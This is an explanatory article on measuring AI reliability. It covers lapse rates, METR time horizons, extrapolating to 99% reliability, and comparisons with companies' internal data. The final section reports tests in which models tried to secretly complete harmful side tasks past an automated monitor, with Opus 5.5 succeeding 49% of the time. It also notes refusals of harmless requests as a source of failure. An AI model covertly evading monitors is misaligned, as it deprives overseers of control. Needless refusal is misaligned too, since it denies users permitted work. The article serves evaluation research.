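A lapse is a failure on an easy task for a reason unrelated to its difficulty. Someone in a vision experiment might blink or press the wrong key. An AI agent might save its answer in the wrong file or refuse a harmless task. If $\lambda$ is the lapse rate and $F(t)$ is the success probability from the logistic curve, then

$$p(t) = (1-\lambda)\,F(t).$$

In 2001, the psychologists Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill showed that, in perception experiments, assuming a lapse rate (the rate of careless failures) of zero can distort the fitted curve. They recommended estimating the rate together with the rest of the curve. When the lapse rate is set to zero, a curve that predicts 99.9% success on a one-minute task gives a careless failure there only a 0.1% chance. If such a failure occurs, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make it more probable.

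Results near the 50% point barely reveal lapses. A lapse rate of 2% lowers success there from 50% to 49%, and telling these apart would take about 10,000 attempts. Even then, slightly lower ability would explain the difference equally well. On tasks so easy that $F$ is practically 1, the same lapse rate lowers success from 100% to 98%, and 150 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one lapse.

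### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a way to express a model's ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Neither horizon is how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

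Nguyen and Fithian describe the suite of 228 software tasks used for the estimates. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time, so it used an expert's value instead.

GPT-5 (August 2025) had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

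The information formula predicts such wide intervals. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026), so the strongest models pass most of the suite, and tasks that a model nearly always passes reveal little about its ability. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

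The human times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data without treating these times as exactly known, and the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

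A task as long as a model's 50% horizon isn't necessarily borderline for that model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the models in their data, repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% under the simple curve, which treats attempts as independent. The 50% is mostly an average over tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, so someone whose task fails once shouldn't expect a second attempt to succeed.

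### From 50% reliability to 99%

Suppose a model's horizons are 10 hours at 50% and 2 hours at 80%. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 10 hours and 4 to 1 at 2 hours, so making a task five times shorter multiplies the odds by four. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Reaching them takes $\log 99 / \log 4$, or about 3.3, such steps. The corresponding task length is

$$\frac{600\text{ minutes}}{5^{3.3}} \approx 3\text{ minutes}.$$

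A model that can do half of all 10-hour tasks would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 3 minutes or less. For GPT-5, the same calculation from its two horizons gives about 30 seconds.

The result depends heavily on the slope. If the 80% horizon were 1.5 hours instead of 2, the 99% horizon would be about 1 minute, and if it were 2.5 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 6 minutes. The curve is also least trustworthy at these lengths. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Shortening a task from 30 minutes to 3 may therefore improve a model's reliability much less than the logistic curve predicts.

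Lapses matter more still. The table shows how a lapse rate of 2% would change the failure rates in the example.

| Time a person needs | Failures without lapses | Failures with a 2% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% | 51% |
| 2 hours | 20% | 21.6% |
| 20 minutes | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 3 minutes | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 30 seconds | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The lapses make failures ten times as common on 30-second tasks but are practically undetectable on 10-hour tasks. They would shorten the 50% horizon only from 10 hours to about 9.5, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's recent estimates. But because the model would fail at least 2% of the time on tasks of any length, it would never reach 99% reliability.

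METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says an accurate estimate would need many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow much like the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. That is plausible if ability alone determines success. If lapses keep the success rate below 99% even on very short tasks, the 50% horizon could keep doubling while there was still no 99% horizon.

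METR's procedure may also remove some lapses. Before the main test, its staff run each model on a small practice set and adjust the software around the model to fix what METR calls "spurious failures". These fixes make sense for measuring ability, but a company that deploys the model with less care may see failures that METR fixed.

### Measured reliability on shorter and more routine work

Direct measurements of reliability on easy tasks are scarce, and most are too small to estimate a low failure rate. In Anthropic's test of 300 legitimate requests about elections, Haiku 5.5 refused one (0.33%). The true rate for similar requests could be from under 0.01% to about 1.8%.

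Companies' records of their own work cover more realistic tasks, though not especially easy ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A single success rate for "research" would hide these differences, and none of these rates could be inferred from a time horizon measured on METR's tasks.

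Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He gives a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models of September 2026. His ratios imply that in real work, OpenAI's models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, 1/133 of that horizon, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

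That ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares different models. When Naam matches the models, METR-style horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These horizons are conversions from a general capability index, not METR measurements, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the METR-style figure would be a good guide to routine work only if these objections explained a very large gap.

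Lapses can't explain most of the gap, since the internal figures imply that a fifth of 12-minute tasks fail. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a large codebase. METR has also found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. Employee tasks can therefore be harder for a model than METR tasks of the same length. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the group's standard for employees.

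### Ability and willingness

A threshold test can show the limit of a model's ability, but developers need other evidence to learn how often the model uses that ability harmfully. Anthropic gave its models 61 harmful coding requests ten times each. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%, although Opus 5.5 is much more capable. These figures still don't measure how often the models cause harm in ordinary use, because every request in the set was harmful.

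A more capable model can give harmful answers more often even if it is no more willing to give them. Opus 4 gave harmful answers to clearly harmful requests more often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 (1.57% compared with 1.04%). Anthropic attributes this partly to Opus 4's greater skill in biology. If two models both try to answer a dangerous question, the one that knows more is more likely to produce something useful to an attacker.

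A model can also score low on a capability test because it is unwilling to do the task. Anthropic tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. On one such test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku 5.5 scored low partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts and partly because it often declined to try.

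Developers who want to estimate the upper limit of a model's ability have to correct for such refusals. Anthropic also tests versions of a model without safety training, and OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biology questions as correct answers. Both corrections make sense for decisions about safeguards, but they make the scores less useful for predicting how the released model will behave, because they remove the effect of its tendency to refuse.
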